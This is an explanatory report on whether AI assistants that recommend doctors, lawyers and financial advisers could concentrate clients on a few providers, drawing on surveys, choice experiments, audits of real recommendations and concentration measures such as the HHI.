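# Will AI assistants concentrate demand on a few providers of professional services?

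## How clients find professionals, and how concentration is measured

Professional services, such as medical and dental care, legal representation and financial advice, are sold by people with specialised training and, usually, a licence. Most clients cannot judge the work themselves, so they have always chosen a provider (the person or firm selling the service) partly on other people's recommendations. In the past few years, many have begun to ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot whom to choose. Here, an assistant is an AI system that answers a client's question by naming or choosing providers. It usually gives a shortlist, often of three names.

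If a large share of clients ask AI assistants for recommendations, and most of them get the same names, a few practices in each town could end up with most of the work. Economists would call this a rise in the concentration of demand, the degree to which clients in one market go to a few providers. Whether it happens depends on how clients behave, how assistants pick names and some features of the professions. Even if assistants strongly favor a few practices, their recommendations can move rather few clients.

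### Finding a professional before assistants

For decades, referrals and word of mouth were the main ways people found a new doctor, according to Medical Economics' *Patients turn to AI, social media when choosing doctors, survey finds* (2025). Often a family doctor refers the patient to a particular specialist, and some insurance plans pay the specialist only with that referral. Insurers also publish directories of the doctors they cover, which rules out much of the market before the patient has compared anyone.

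People found lawyers in much the same way. In an older survey, reported by the trade news site Legal Futures in *High level of consumer satisfaction with legal services providers, says research*, people most often chose a legal provider from their own past experience or on the advice of someone they trusted. Internet searches came next, ahead of traditional advertising. Financial advisers also rely on personal recommendations, and on introductions from accountants, banks and employers, though surveys of client behaviour cover them far less well than doctors and lawyers.

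Search engines then moved part of this online. Local Impact (2026), a company that sells reputation management to law firms, surveyed 1,068 US adults who had hired a lawyer in the previous three years. Of these, 36% first found the firm they contacted through Google search, 33% through a personal referral and 6% through a legal directory.

Clients compared few providers under all of these arrangements. In the same survey, 54% had researched two or three firms and 19% had looked at only one. The pattern is similar in England and Wales, where just over a quarter of legal clients examined a single provider in detail before choosing, a further quarter examined two, and 15% examined three or more, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Consumer understanding and use of Digital Comparison Tools*. The share who shop around has risen from 28% in 2019 to 44%, according to the tracker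 survey reported in Legal Futures' *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services*.

An assistant's list of three names is no shorter than the list most clients already used. Two neighbours who each ask a friend will often hear about different dentists, because their friends go to different dentists. If they ask the same assistant instead, their recommendations come from one model and largely the same web pages.

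### What an assistant changes

Search results also steer people, since most clicks go to the top of the page, but the other options stay in view. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) contrasts a results page, which shows ten options, with an assistant's answer, which often names only three. A provider in eighth place on a results page gets a few clients, while one the assistant leaves out gets none from that conversation, and the client may never learn that the practice exists.

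Some assistants can also make the booking, though so far this has reached restaurants ahead of the professions. In July 2026 the review platform Yelp agreed to supply its ratings and reviews to ChatGPT, and from August users in the US and Canada could reserve tables and join waiting lists through Yelp inside the chat (Mendes 2026, *ChatGPT users can now book tables and join restaurant waitlists through Yelp*). Chatbots typically cannot reach a doctor's scheduling system or confirm insurance cover with certainty, and they send users to other platforms for both, according to EMARKETER's *AI is shaping consumer decisions to switch doctors* (2026). Microsoft has said it is working on provider directories and appointment booking for US users, as the technology site Tech Defused reported.

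Whether an assistant can book appointments matters because each extra step gives the client a chance to reconsider. Someone who has to leave the chat, look up the practice and phone it may see a competitor or find that the practice isn't taking new clients. An assistant that books the first available provider removes most of those chances.

### How many clients ask an assistant

About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and 60% read the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026). Health is one of the most common subjects. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). That figure covers health questions of every kind worldwide, including those about symptoms and insurance bills, so it is very weak evidence of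 how people choose a doctor.

Representative polls have the same limitation. In June 2026 Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Finding a provider was not one of the eight, and the closest was help in deciding whether to go to a doctor, which 15% had sought. A few months earlier, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) similarly found that 32% had used AI for health information in the past year, and 16% for help in deciding whether to seek care. Neither poll measured how many people used AI to choose a doctor, and someone who decides to see one after a chat may well go to the doctor they already have.

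Microsoft's data are more direct evidence, because they record what people typed. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 into twelve categories of intent. Questions about navigating the health system, insurance and benefits made up 5.8% of the total, according to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, and requests for a local clinician are only part of that. Assistants could still be involved in a large share of choices of doctor, because a person may ask about symptoms thirty times a year but look for a new doctor once in five years.

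Most of the evidence on how clients choose a professional comes from companies with something to sell. The largest figure for doctors comes from the *2026 Patient Choice Report* (2026) by rater8, a firm that helps medical practices manage their reviews. Of 992 US adults surveyed, 47% had used AI to research providers, up from 31% nine months earlier. When asked which sources most influence their choice, 36% named AI tools, compared with 43% each for friends and family and for insurers' websites, and 32% for a doctor's referral.

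These numbers are probably too high for the country as a whole. It would be odd if 47% of adults used AI to research providers when Pew found that only 34% used chatbots for any of eight much broader health purposes. Some of the gap may come from respondents who counted Google's summaries as AI. The age pattern is also suspicious, because rater8 found the heaviest use among people aged 45 to 60 and light use among those under 30, whereas Pew found that young adults were the most likely to use chatbots for health.

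For lawyers, surveys allow a comparison of what people say they would do with what they did. The share of consumers who said they would use ChatGPT to research a lawyer rose from 9% in 2023 to 28.1% in 2025, according to Attorney at Work's *How Clients Find Lawyers in 2025* (2025). LawRank's *Impact of AI on Legal Industry Marketing* (2026) put the share at 41.9% in 2026. Yet among people in Local Impact's survey who had hired a lawyer, only 9% first found the firm through an AI tool. That 9% probably understates current use, because some of them hired their lawyer as long ago as 2023. At the low end, in a survey of 320 people looking for a personal injury lawyer, 13% used AI for early research and fewer than 2% would use it to find and hire a lawyer, according to AttorneySync's *2026 Legal Service Consumer Choice Report* (2026).

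Many people also check what the assistant tells them. BrightLocal's *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations* (2026) found that 45% of US consumers had asked AI to recommend a local business of any kind in the past year, up from 6% a year earlier, and that 97% of those users at least sometimes compared the answer with real reviews. Near Media's *Start with Google, Alexa+ Local, SEO v. AEO, Local AI Varies* reported that only 18% of people searching for a local business would contact one straight from an AI answer. The rest mostly go to Google for reviews, directions and contact details. This checking weakens the assistant's influence less than it seems to, because a client who looks up the suggested names on Google is still choosing from the assistant's list.

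Assistants now probably influence between a tenth and a third of new choices of doctor or lawyer in the United States, though the figure is uncertain and rising quickly. Where the assistant is one of several influences, the share of clients who choose the provider it recommends must be lower.

### What sets professional services apart

Much of what is known about rankings and concentration comes from markets for songs, apps, restaurants and household goods. Professional services differ from these in some ways that favor concentration and in others that work against it.

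The most important difference is that professional services are largely credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot fully judge their quality even after receiving them. A diner knows by the end of a meal whether it was good, but a patient whose back pain fades after surgery cannot tell whether the operation cured it, whether it would have faded anyway, or whether a cheaper treatment would have worked as well. Clients of lawyers and financial advisers face a similar problem, since a lost case may have been unwinnable and a portfolio's good year may have been luck.

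Clients still rate providers, based on what they can see. When rater8 asked which complaints in reviews would stop people from booking, rude staff and a doctor who did not listen tied for first at 52% each, followed by substandard care at 45% and long waits at 41%. An average rating is therefore informative about service, but much less so about clinical or legal skill.

Licensing works partly as a remedy because the state sets a minimum standard of quality by letting only qualified people practise, but it also slows the arrival of new providers when demand rises. It also leaves public records. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, publishes lists of clinicians and star ratings for hospitals and nursing homes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission publishes advisory firms' disciplinary disclosures. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that consumers rely on crowd ratings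 far more than on such official records.

These markets are also local. People want a dentist nearby, and 55% of rater8's respondents began their search for a doctor with some version of "[specialty] near me". A dental practice with a tiny fraction of national revenue may dominate its own town, so national figures can hide local concentration. Video consultations and online legal services make location less important for some kinds of work.

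Capacity is tighter than in most markets because a dentist can treat only so many patients in a week. Prices also often can't adjust to demand. In US health care, insurers negotiate fees with providers in advance, and a patient usually pays the same share of the bill at any dentist in the plan. A less popular dentist then can't easily attract patients by charging less, and a popular one can't raise fees to reduce demand, so patients choose mostly by reputation and convenience. Lawyers and financial advisers mostly set their own fees, so those whom assistants overlook can also compete on price.

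### Measuring concentration in a town of ten dentists

Two measures are enough for most purposes. The top-three share is the percentage of clients, or of recommendations, that goes to the three largest providers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all providers. Squaring gives large providers extra weight. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny providers, to 10,000, for a monopoly, and competition authorities use it to screen mergers.

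In a town where ten dentists each have 10% of the patients, the HHI is 10 × 10², or 1,000, and the top-three share is 30%. If instead one dentist has 30%, three have 15% each, and the other six have a little over 4% each, the top-three share is 60% and the HHI is about 1,679. The largest share adds 900 to the index, the next three add 675 together, and the other six add only about 104. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives about six, so the town is roughly as concentrated as one with six dentists of equal size.

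The same formulas can be applied to shares of recommendations (how often assistants name each dentist), shares of new clients in a given year, or shares of all clients, including the many who have not thought about changing dentist for a decade. These measures are easy to confuse.

Suppose the lopsided shares above are shares of recommendations. If each shortlist has three names, a dentist with 30% of all mentions appears on 90% of shortlists. Suppose too that the town's patients start out evenly spread across dentists and that 10% of them change dentist each year. Of those who change, 30% ask an assistant and choose evenly among the names it gives, while the other 70% spread themselves evenly across all dentists. Only 3% of the town's patients then choose a dentist through an assistant each year (10% × 30%).

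The favourite's share of new clients is 16% (30% of 30% plus 70% of 10%). After one year, its share of all clients is 10.6% (90% of 10% plus 10% of 16%).

| Shares of | Favourite | Each of the next three | Top-three share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 30% | 15% | 60% | 1,679 |
| New clients | 16% | 11.5% | 39% | 1,061 |
| All clients, after one year | 10.6% | 10.2% | 30.9% | 1,001 |
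| All clients, after ten years | 13.9% | 11.0% | 35.9% | 1,026 |

An audit of assistants' answers in this town would show heavy concentration, but the dentists' patient records would show almost none of it. Over time, each dentist's share of all clients slowly moves towards its share of new clients, but never passes it unless something else changes, such as more people asking assistants or the recommendations becoming more lopsided.

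In rater8's survey, 47% of adults had chosen a new doctor in the past year, and 39% of those who switched named AI among their main influences. If those figures are right, AI influences the choice of doctor for about 18% of the market each year, six times the 3% in the example. But it is hard to believe that 47% of adults replaced their doctor in a year, and some were probably adding a specialist while keeping their family doctor. In the same survey, 39% gave "they know my medical history" as the main reason for staying with their current primary care doctor. Such loyalty limits switching, which keeps the 3% low.

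In some professions, nearly all of a year's clients are new. People usually hire a divorce lawyer only once, so a firm that depends on divorce cases has to find almost all its clients each year. If assistants concentrate new divorce clients on a few firms, the change will affect such a firm's whole business within months. It would take much longer to affect a financial adviser who keeps clients for twenty years, and a dentist would fall somewhere in between.

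### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting concentration can be set out as five premises.

1. Clients follow assistants: they ask which provider to use and go to one of the names they get.
2. Assistants rank by ratings and visibility, that is, by average ratings and by signs of prominence such as the review count, the number of reviews a provider has.
3. Assistants name the same few providers to different clients.
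4. Being named produces more ratings, so today's favourites are more likely to be tomorrow's.
5. The named providers can take the extra clients.

The argument needs all of these conditions to hold to a fair degree, and each can be only partly true. The adoption figures suggest that, for now, clients follow assistants to a moderate extent. Many people ask an assistant, but fewer go directly to the provider it recommends. These numbers are growing so fast that any estimate will soon be out of date.

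Concentration depends heavily on whether assistants give different clients the same names. Suppose everyone in the ten-dentist town asks an assistant and picks from a shortlist of three. If the shortlists rotate evenly through all ten dentists, each gets 10% of the clients and the HHI stays at 1,000, even though everyone follows the advice. If every client gets the same shortlist, three dentists share all the new clients equally and the HHI of new clients rises to 3,333.

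Ratings and visibility could explain why different assistants' shortlists would coincide, since every assistant can find the same prominent names. Being chosen can also raise a professional's ratings and visibility. The table above leaves out this feedback by holding recommendations fixed for ten years, and concentration among all clients levels off well below concentration among recommendations. If each year's new patients leave reviews that push the favourite further up the next year's shortlists, recommendations shift towards the favourite and concentration among clients levels off at a higher point. But if the favourites are already full, bookings don't become more concentrated, because the patients they turn away go to somebody else.

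Even a sound argument of this kind would show only that clients concentrate on a few providers, not that this harms them. The HHI does not measure harm either. Two towns can both have an HHI of 1,679, one because the most careful dentist has drawn the most patients, and the other because the practice with the friendliest receptionist has collected the most reviews.

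## What assistants weigh when they recommend a provider

The second premise combines average rating and review count, which often rank providers differently. Review count measures visibility more than quality. A town's top dentist may be the one with 4.9 stars from 14 reviews or the one with 4.4 stars from 900, depending on which number an assistant uses.

An assistant that relies on review counts will tend to concentrate demand by sending people to practices that are already busy. One that relies on average ratings could just as well send them to a small practice whose few patients like it, because extra patients raise an average only if they are happier than the earlier ones.

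Researchers have used two methods to test how assistants choose providers. Some show a model a set of invented providers and record which one it picks. Others ask an ordinary question, such as who is the best doctor in Denver, and look up the providers it names. Average rating affects the choice among invented providers more than anything else the model is shown, but review count and other signs of prominence predict the answers to ordinary questions far better than ratings do.

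### A choice among five invented doctors

In a real directory, a doctor with a high rating may also have many reviews, a hospital post and a good website, so nobody can tell which of these led to the recommendation. A randomized choice experiment avoids this problem by using invented doctors. The researcher draws each feature of a profile at random, shows the model several profiles, asks it to pick one, and repeats this thousands of times. A high rating is then as likely to come with a high fee as with a low one. The other features average out, so the difference between how often the model picks high-rated and low-rated profiles is the effect of the rating alone.

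Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, applied the method to family doctors. Each question showed five doctors, all board-certified, accepting new patients and within 20 minutes of the patient. Their other details varied at random: the rating (3.9, 4.3 or 4.7), the number of reviews (12, 85 or 400), the fee for a first visit ($90, $140 or $190), the age of the latest review, years in practice, and a few features such as video appointments. Names suggested the doctor's gender and ethnicity. The fictional patient was new in town, chronically ill or uninsured, and asked in one of nine wordings. Seven models answered 3,024 questions and several variations of them, for a total of 40,068 responses to score.

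A model that chose blindly would pick each doctor 20% of the time. The main effects, in percentage points, were these.

| Change in the profile | Change in the chance of being picked |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| First-visit fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
| Fifth on the list instead of first | −6.2 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 |
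| Video appointments available | +2.8 |
| Practice responds to patient feedback | +2.1 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 |
| University hospital affiliation | +0.3 (no clear effect) |

Because the three ratings were equally common, the models must have picked doctors rated 3.9 about 7% of the time, those rated 4.3 about 15% and those rated 4.7 about 38%. Going from 3.9 to 4.3 added 8 percentage points, and going from 4.3 to 4.7 added 23. This is the pattern to expect if the models favored the best rating available in each question, since about 87% of the questions included at least one doctor rated 4.7.

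Dividing the rating effect by the fee effect gives an estimate that raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 affected recommendations as much as lowering the fee by $157 a visit. That is more than the whole range of fees in the experiment, so it is only a rough guide. The estimate was about $47 for the uninsured patient and $366 for the one new in town. For insured patients who pay the same at any doctor in their plan, the fee doesn't affect the comparison, so there is one less factor to weigh against the rating.

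Review count had about a quarter of the effect of the rating. It also strengthened the effect of a high rating, so a doctor with 4.7 stars from 400 patients was chosen more often than the two separate effects would predict together. That is reasonable, because a high average from 12 patients can be luck. The features closest to professional experience hardly mattered. Twenty extra years in practice helped a doctor no more than replying to feedback did.

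### List order, names and the reasons models give

The penalty for being listed fifth comes from a position effect, the extra chance of being chosen that comes only from being listed higher. Doctors listed second and third did as well as those listed first, while those listed fourth lost 3.3 points. Whoever orders the list a model reads, such as a directory or booking site, can therefore shift patients between doctors even when nothing about the doctors changes.

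The size of this effect probably depends partly on which models were tested. One of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the first hotel shown 88% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality, when Kireyev (2026) had models book hotels in *PriceBench*. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an experiment with shopping agents, being listed first offset a price difference of over 80% for the same model, 14% for GPT-4o mini (also among the seven), and at most 3.2% for the models that took price into account.

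Names also affected the choices. Doctors with female names gained 2.5 points over those with male names. Compared with White-sounding names, Hispanic and South Asian names gained almost 3 points and Black names 1.3, while East Asian names made no clear difference. Studies of human employers have found the opposite for Black-sounding names, which got fewer callbacks on identical résumés. Results also varied among names within the same group, so some of the effect may come from particular names rather than the group. These effects are small compared with that of the rating, but when the leading candidates have equal ratings and fees, a small effect can decide the recommendation, and it will decide it the same way for everyone who asks that model.

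The models rarely mentioned gender, ethnicity or list position when explaining their choices. Gillani and Baig asked for a reason with each choice and coded 21,143 of these reasons. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of reasons mentioned the rating. Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03%, and list position in at most 4%, though position accounted for about 8% of the total influence of all the features. In a companion experiment on hotels, models also used review count but seldom mentioned it, and one model cited the hotel's brand in up to 55% of its reasons although brand barely affected the choices.

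An assistant's own account of why it recommended a provider is poor evidence of what it weighed. In April 2023, Parikh, Oca and colleagues asked three chatbots for eyelid surgeons in the 20 largest US cities (*Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, 2024). ChatGPT's stated criteria were credentials, experience and patient reviews. But the researchers discarded 38% of its suggestions, mostly because the surgeon worked in another city, and they could not find 15 of the named surgeons.

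### Do newer models choose differently?

Six of the seven models in the physician experiment were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024. Few people choosing a doctor in late 2026 use models like these, but two checks on better models found the same preference for high ratings.

In a pilot by Gillani and Baig, four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) each answered 50 of the same questions. They picked doctors rated 4.7 between 39% and 43% of the time, and doctors rated 3.9 at most 1% of the time. They also picked doctors with 400 reviews more often than those with 12, by 19 to 27 points, a much wider gap than the 8.4 points among the small models. This is weak evidence that better models may give more weight to review count even when the rating is right next to it, because each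 model answered only 50 questions and the researchers ran the pilot inside a coding tool with different settings.

The other check is the hotel experiment, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* by Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), which used the same three ratings. It tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under the full procedure, and several older ones. Raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31.6 points, almost the same as for doctors, and raising its number of reviews from 45 to 2,100 added 8.3. All twelve models preferred higher-rated and cheaper hotels. List order barely affected most of them, though Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. Two of the researchers disclose that they work for a travel company. Two of the three also worked on the physician study, so the two experiments are not fully independent.

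Among the 28 models that Kireyev tested, the more capable ones chose more consistently, but how models weighed price against review score varied greatly, even between models from the same company. The size of the rating effect will therefore differ between assistants and may change when an assistant is updated.

A larger problem is that the experiment leaves out how the assistant finds candidates. It gives the assistant profiles of five invented doctors, but when someone asks for a good family doctor, the assistant has to come up with the candidates itself, from memory or by searching the web.

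Invented doctors also have no reputation beyond what is on the card. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models equivalent material under the names of different publishers, journals and shops. The larger models strongly preferred certain names. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names on real news stories, the models' choices shifted with the names, and an instruction to be unbiased did little to prevent this. A famous hospital or national law firm may well have a similar advantage over an equally rated rival, which a study of made-up family doctors would miss.

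### Real recommendations in 100 metropolitan areas

In August 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki asked AI assistants to recommend primary care doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They used everyday wording, such as a request for the best three in Denver. They then looked up every name in official records, using Medicare's for the health providers and the Securities and Exchange Commission's for the financial advisers.

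They compared three conditions. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, answered from memory. A mid-tier commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra, answered the same questions both from memory and with web search, so any difference between its two sets of answers comes from the search.

When the models answered from memory, they mostly made up doctors. Only 4% of the doctors the open-weight model named matched a clinician in the right city, and those matches were luck. Every question asked for primary care, but only 11% of the matched clinicians worked in it, about what picking clinicians at random from the register would give (13.5%). For the commercial model, 10.8% of names matched, and most of those were primary care doctors. Nearly half of its other names belonged to a real clinician in a different city, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

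With search, 63.9% of the doctors the same model named matched. Search also raised the share of doctor questions for which the model named somebody from 67% to 93%. Results for hospitals and advisory firms changed much less, probably because so much has been written about them that the model could already name many of them without search.

| | Matched without search | Matched with search | Sources that are government sites | Quality of matched providers, with search |
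|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% | 0.3% | No clear difference from other doctors |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% | 35.8% | 4.44 stars (local average 2.88) |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% | 10.4% | 3.50 stars (local average 3.37) |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% | 20.7% | 1.7% have a misconduct disclosure (all firms 5.1%) |

The match rates understate how many names were real, because a practice that is in the suburbs or has changed its name counts as a miss. Counting doctors anywhere in the metropolitan area raised the match rate with search only slightly, to 67.8%.

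Search mattered most to people outside the biggest cities. Without it, the commercial model's match rate for advisory firms was 53.4% in the largest third of areas and 36.6% in the smallest. With search, doctors, nursing homes and advisory firms matched about equally often in large and small areas.

The 2023 test of eyelid surgeons also supports this. Parikh and colleagues discarded 38% of ChatGPT's suggestions but only 4.6% of those from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web. Clients usually can't tell which kind of answer they have. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that a list produced from memory looks just like one the assistant has checked.

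### What search does to the choice of firm

Search also changed which real providers the model named, most clearly among advisory firms. Registered firms in the United States must disclose criminal, regulatory and civil findings against them, and 5.1% have something to disclose. The share was 18.3% among firms that the commercial model named from memory and 39.4% for the open-weight model. With search, the share fell to 1.7%.

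Larger firms are more likely to have had a problem with at least one employee, but this explains only part of the excess. Among firms with more than 100 employees, 22.6% had a disclosure, compared with 31.5% of those the commercial model named from memory and 8.8% of those it named with search.

Ibrahim and Zaki suspect that fame is behind this. A model best recalls the firms that people write about most, and a fine or a lawsuit gets a firm written about. They could not inspect the training data, so this is a guess, though a good one. If it is right, an assistant answering from memory favors prominent firms, even when their prominence comes from bad publicity.

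Search also spread the recommendations across more firms. The model named 266 different registered firms from memory and 506 with search, using the same set of questions. The share of large firms among the matches fell from 55% to 13%, as smaller local firms replaced the few national names that the model kept recommending from memory. This should ease concerns about concentration, at least for financial advice.

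The quality of the providers the model named depended on the sources its search found. For nursing homes, more than a third of the sources were government sites, mostly Medicare's comparison pages, which rate each home from one to five stars. The homes the model named averaged 4.44 stars, about a star and a half above the local average. For doctors, the model found almost no official sources and relied on hospital groups' marketing and appointment-booking pages. The doctors it named were real, but there was no clear sign that they were better than average.

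The strongest evidence that assistants follow ratings when they answer an open-ended question comes from nursing homes, where the ratings are official and based on inspections, staffing and other measures rather than public reviews. That result depends on which web pages the model retrieves. Some of the cited nursing-home pages were already commercial copies of Medicare's data, built to attract search traffic, and any provider that wants to be recommended has a reason to build more of them.

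### Popular restaurants, ordinary ratings

The official registers don't record clients' star ratings or the number of reviews, so they can't show whether assistants rely on ratings or review counts. To find out, Ibrahim and Zaki studied restaurants in 13 metropolitan areas, because Google Maps shows both numbers for every restaurant. They compared the restaurants that the models named with a random sample from city inspection lists, which include almost every place that serves food, regardless of quality.

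The typical restaurant had 357 reviews, and the average rating was 4.42 stars. Restaurants named by the open-weight model had 5.3 times the typical number of reviews. Those named by the commercial model had 3.6 times the typical number when it answered from memory and 2.9 times when it used search. Their ratings were only 0.07, 0.10 and 0.11 stars above average, respectively.

A tenth of a star is a small difference, but star ratings vary much less than review counts, so Ibrahim and Zaki compared the two in standard deviations, which measure how much each number varies from one restaurant to the next. With search, the restaurants the models named were 0.93 standard deviations above the norm in review count and 0.35 above in rating. Across the three conditions, the models favoured well-known places three to five times as strongly as well-liked ones.

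Google Maps results are also skewed towards popular, highly rated places. When the researchers ran ordinary restaurant searches there, the top results had 4.8 times the typical review count and ratings 0.17 stars higher. By review count, the commercial model was less skewed towards popular places than Google's own results. A client who switches from Google to such an assistant therefore sees fewer names, but those names are no more dominated by famous places.

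*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026), a much larger study of restaurants in Bali, separates two steps that the American comparison combines. Pitenin listed all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas popular with tourists, then repeatedly put 96 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search. Of the 4,776 places, 85.6% never appeared in any assistant's answers. Places with more reviews were more likely to appear (odds ratio 1.64, where 1 would mean no connection), as were those with their own website (1.92), a listed price range (1.54) or mentions elsewhere on the web (1.44). Places with higher star ratings were no more likely to appear.

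Rating did matter among the places an assistant named, where better-rated ones were more likely to come first (1.17). The company that paid for the study sells AI visibility services, so it has an interest in showing that most businesses are invisible to AI. But Pitenin registered the analysis before collecting the main data, and the company would have had little reason to invent the rating result.

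### Getting considered and getting picked

The Bali result explains most of the apparent conflict. An assistant answering an open question first gathers candidates, then chooses among them. Visibility determines which candidates it considers, and ratings matter mostly when it chooses. Tests with invented doctors can measure only this second step.

In the physician experiment, the rating had almost four times the effect of the review count, and this was not because the experiment compared a wider range of ratings. Measured against the variation among real restaurants, the gap between 3.9 and 4.7 stars is about 2.4 standard deviations, and the gap between 12 and 400 reviews is about 2.7. The order reverses when the assistant has to find the candidates itself. In the open restaurant questions, review count had three to five times the effect of the rating.

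Another reason the restaurants that assistants name have such ordinary ratings is that ratings bunch near the top of the scale. If the best-known places in town all score between 4.3 and 4.7, an assistant that always picked the highest-rated of them could raise the average only slightly. Review counts, by contrast, have no upper limit.

Evidence from other markets also suggests that most providers are eliminated at the first step. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) ran about 37,000 commercial questions through OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search and tracked 533 brands, mostly of software and business services. Every brand in the two most prominent groups appeared at least once in what the models read or wrote, but about half of the specialist and regional brands never did. Yet the most famous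 brands were recommended only 25% to 41% of the times they appeared, slightly less often than their nearest challengers. All the researchers work for a company that advises brands on AI marketing.

For doctors, the closest equivalent to the Bali count is in *AEO Findability for Independent Practices* (2026), published by MGMA, an American association of medical practice managers. Researchers picked 200 independent practices at random and asked GPT-5.5 roughly 25 questions per practice, of the kind a patient might ask in that city and specialty. None of the 200 was named. Woo (2026), whose company did the research, sells AI marketing to practices like these, which is reason for some caution. The result is still plausible, because a large city has hundreds of practices and each answer has room for only a few. Zero out of 200 means that the true share of practices that would be named is probably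 below about 1.5%. Among those the model did name, doctors affiliated with hospitals were the largest group in four of the nine types of question.

That finding seems to conflict with the physician experiment, where a hospital affiliation had no effect on the models' choices, but the two-step account fits both. A hospital's website gives each of its doctors a page that a search can find, so the affiliation gets a doctor considered. Once the models compare doctors side by side, the affiliation no longer affects their choice.

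In the ten-dentist town, suppose a search returns the four dentists with the most reviews, and the assistant names the three best-rated of those four. If ratings and review counts are unrelated, the best-rated dentist in town has a 40% chance of being named. The dentist with the fewest reviews has no chance, however good the rating. One would correctly conclude that the assistant goes by ratings from looking only at how it chooses among the four, and that it goes by popularity from looking only at the names it gives.

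The premise that assistants rank providers by ratings and visibility therefore holds. Visibility is the greater concern for concentration because it excludes most providers before anyone compares their ratings.

The experiments show that a higher rating causes the models to pick a doctor more often, because they change only the doctor's rating. But they cannot show how often real assistants have comparable ratings available, and their short text cards leave out the photographs, written reviews and reputation that come with real doctors.

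The audits cover real names but cannot establish cause. Restaurants with thousands of reviews are also older, more central and more often in the newspapers, and any of these could be why a model recommends them. It is quite possible that the model doesn't use review counts and relies on articles about the best places to eat, whose writers favour the same well-known restaurants. In that case, a practice that bought 500 reviews might gain nothing. The audit by Ibrahim and Zaki tested only one commercial model through its programming interface, so the ChatGPT app, which has its own settings and memory of the user, may answer differently.

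The evidence that separates rating from review count in open questions comes from restaurants, and it may not apply to the professions. Doctors and lawyers have fewer reviews than restaurants, and fewer articles rank them. Neither of the main studies tested dentists or lawyers. The nursing-home result suggests that a profession with a good official rating system that is easy to find online could do much better than restaurants do.

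The balance between the two signals could also shift as assistants gain direct access to directories, as ChatGPT has with Yelp. A model that reads a directory gets a list of profiles with the ratings side by side, much like the five doctors in the experiment. Average ratings should then count for more, giving a small, well-liked practice a better chance. Much would depend on how many profiles the directory sends and in what order. If it sends only its ten most-reviewed dentists, the small practice would be left out regardless of its rating.

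## Whether assistants name the same few providers

Different assistants draw on much of the same web content, so a practice that is visible to one is probably visible to the others. If they all recommend the same names, the result is algorithmic monoculture, in which many people make the same choices because they rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one pest can wipe out a region that grows a single crop.

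### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm works normally and is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use a vendor's ranking, which is the same for every firm. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

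Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to a firm, and every ranking is either exactly right or exactly backwards. Recruiters rank the candidates correctly 70% of the time and the algorithm 80%. The average value of each firm's hire is then as follows.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 5.13 | 5.13 | 10.26 |
| A uses the algorithm, B its recruiter | 5.82 | 4.82 | 10.64 |
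| Both use the algorithm | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Each firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and both end up with worse people than if neither had. The damage comes when the algorithm ranks the candidates backwards. The firm that hires first then takes the worst candidate, and the second firm, using the same ranking, takes the next worst and leaves the best one without a job. An independent recruiter would have caught the mistake 70% of the time.

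Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if the rankings meet two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either is better, on average, than the second. The other is that a firm that hires second does better when its rival chose from a less accurate ranking.

Choosing a dentist differs from hiring because many patients can choose the same dentist. As long as the best dentist has room, an accurate shared ranking sends every patient there and leaves none of them worse off. The paradox can apply once that dentist is full and the assistant sends the next patient to the second dentist on the same list.

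Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate the danger of firms sharing an algorithm, and point out that sharing one doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If every firm ranks applicants identically, the second firm hires the first firm's runner-up, and as many people find work as before. This is less reassuring for dentists, because a firm fills a vacancy with one person but a top-ranked dentist can take hundreds of patients who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

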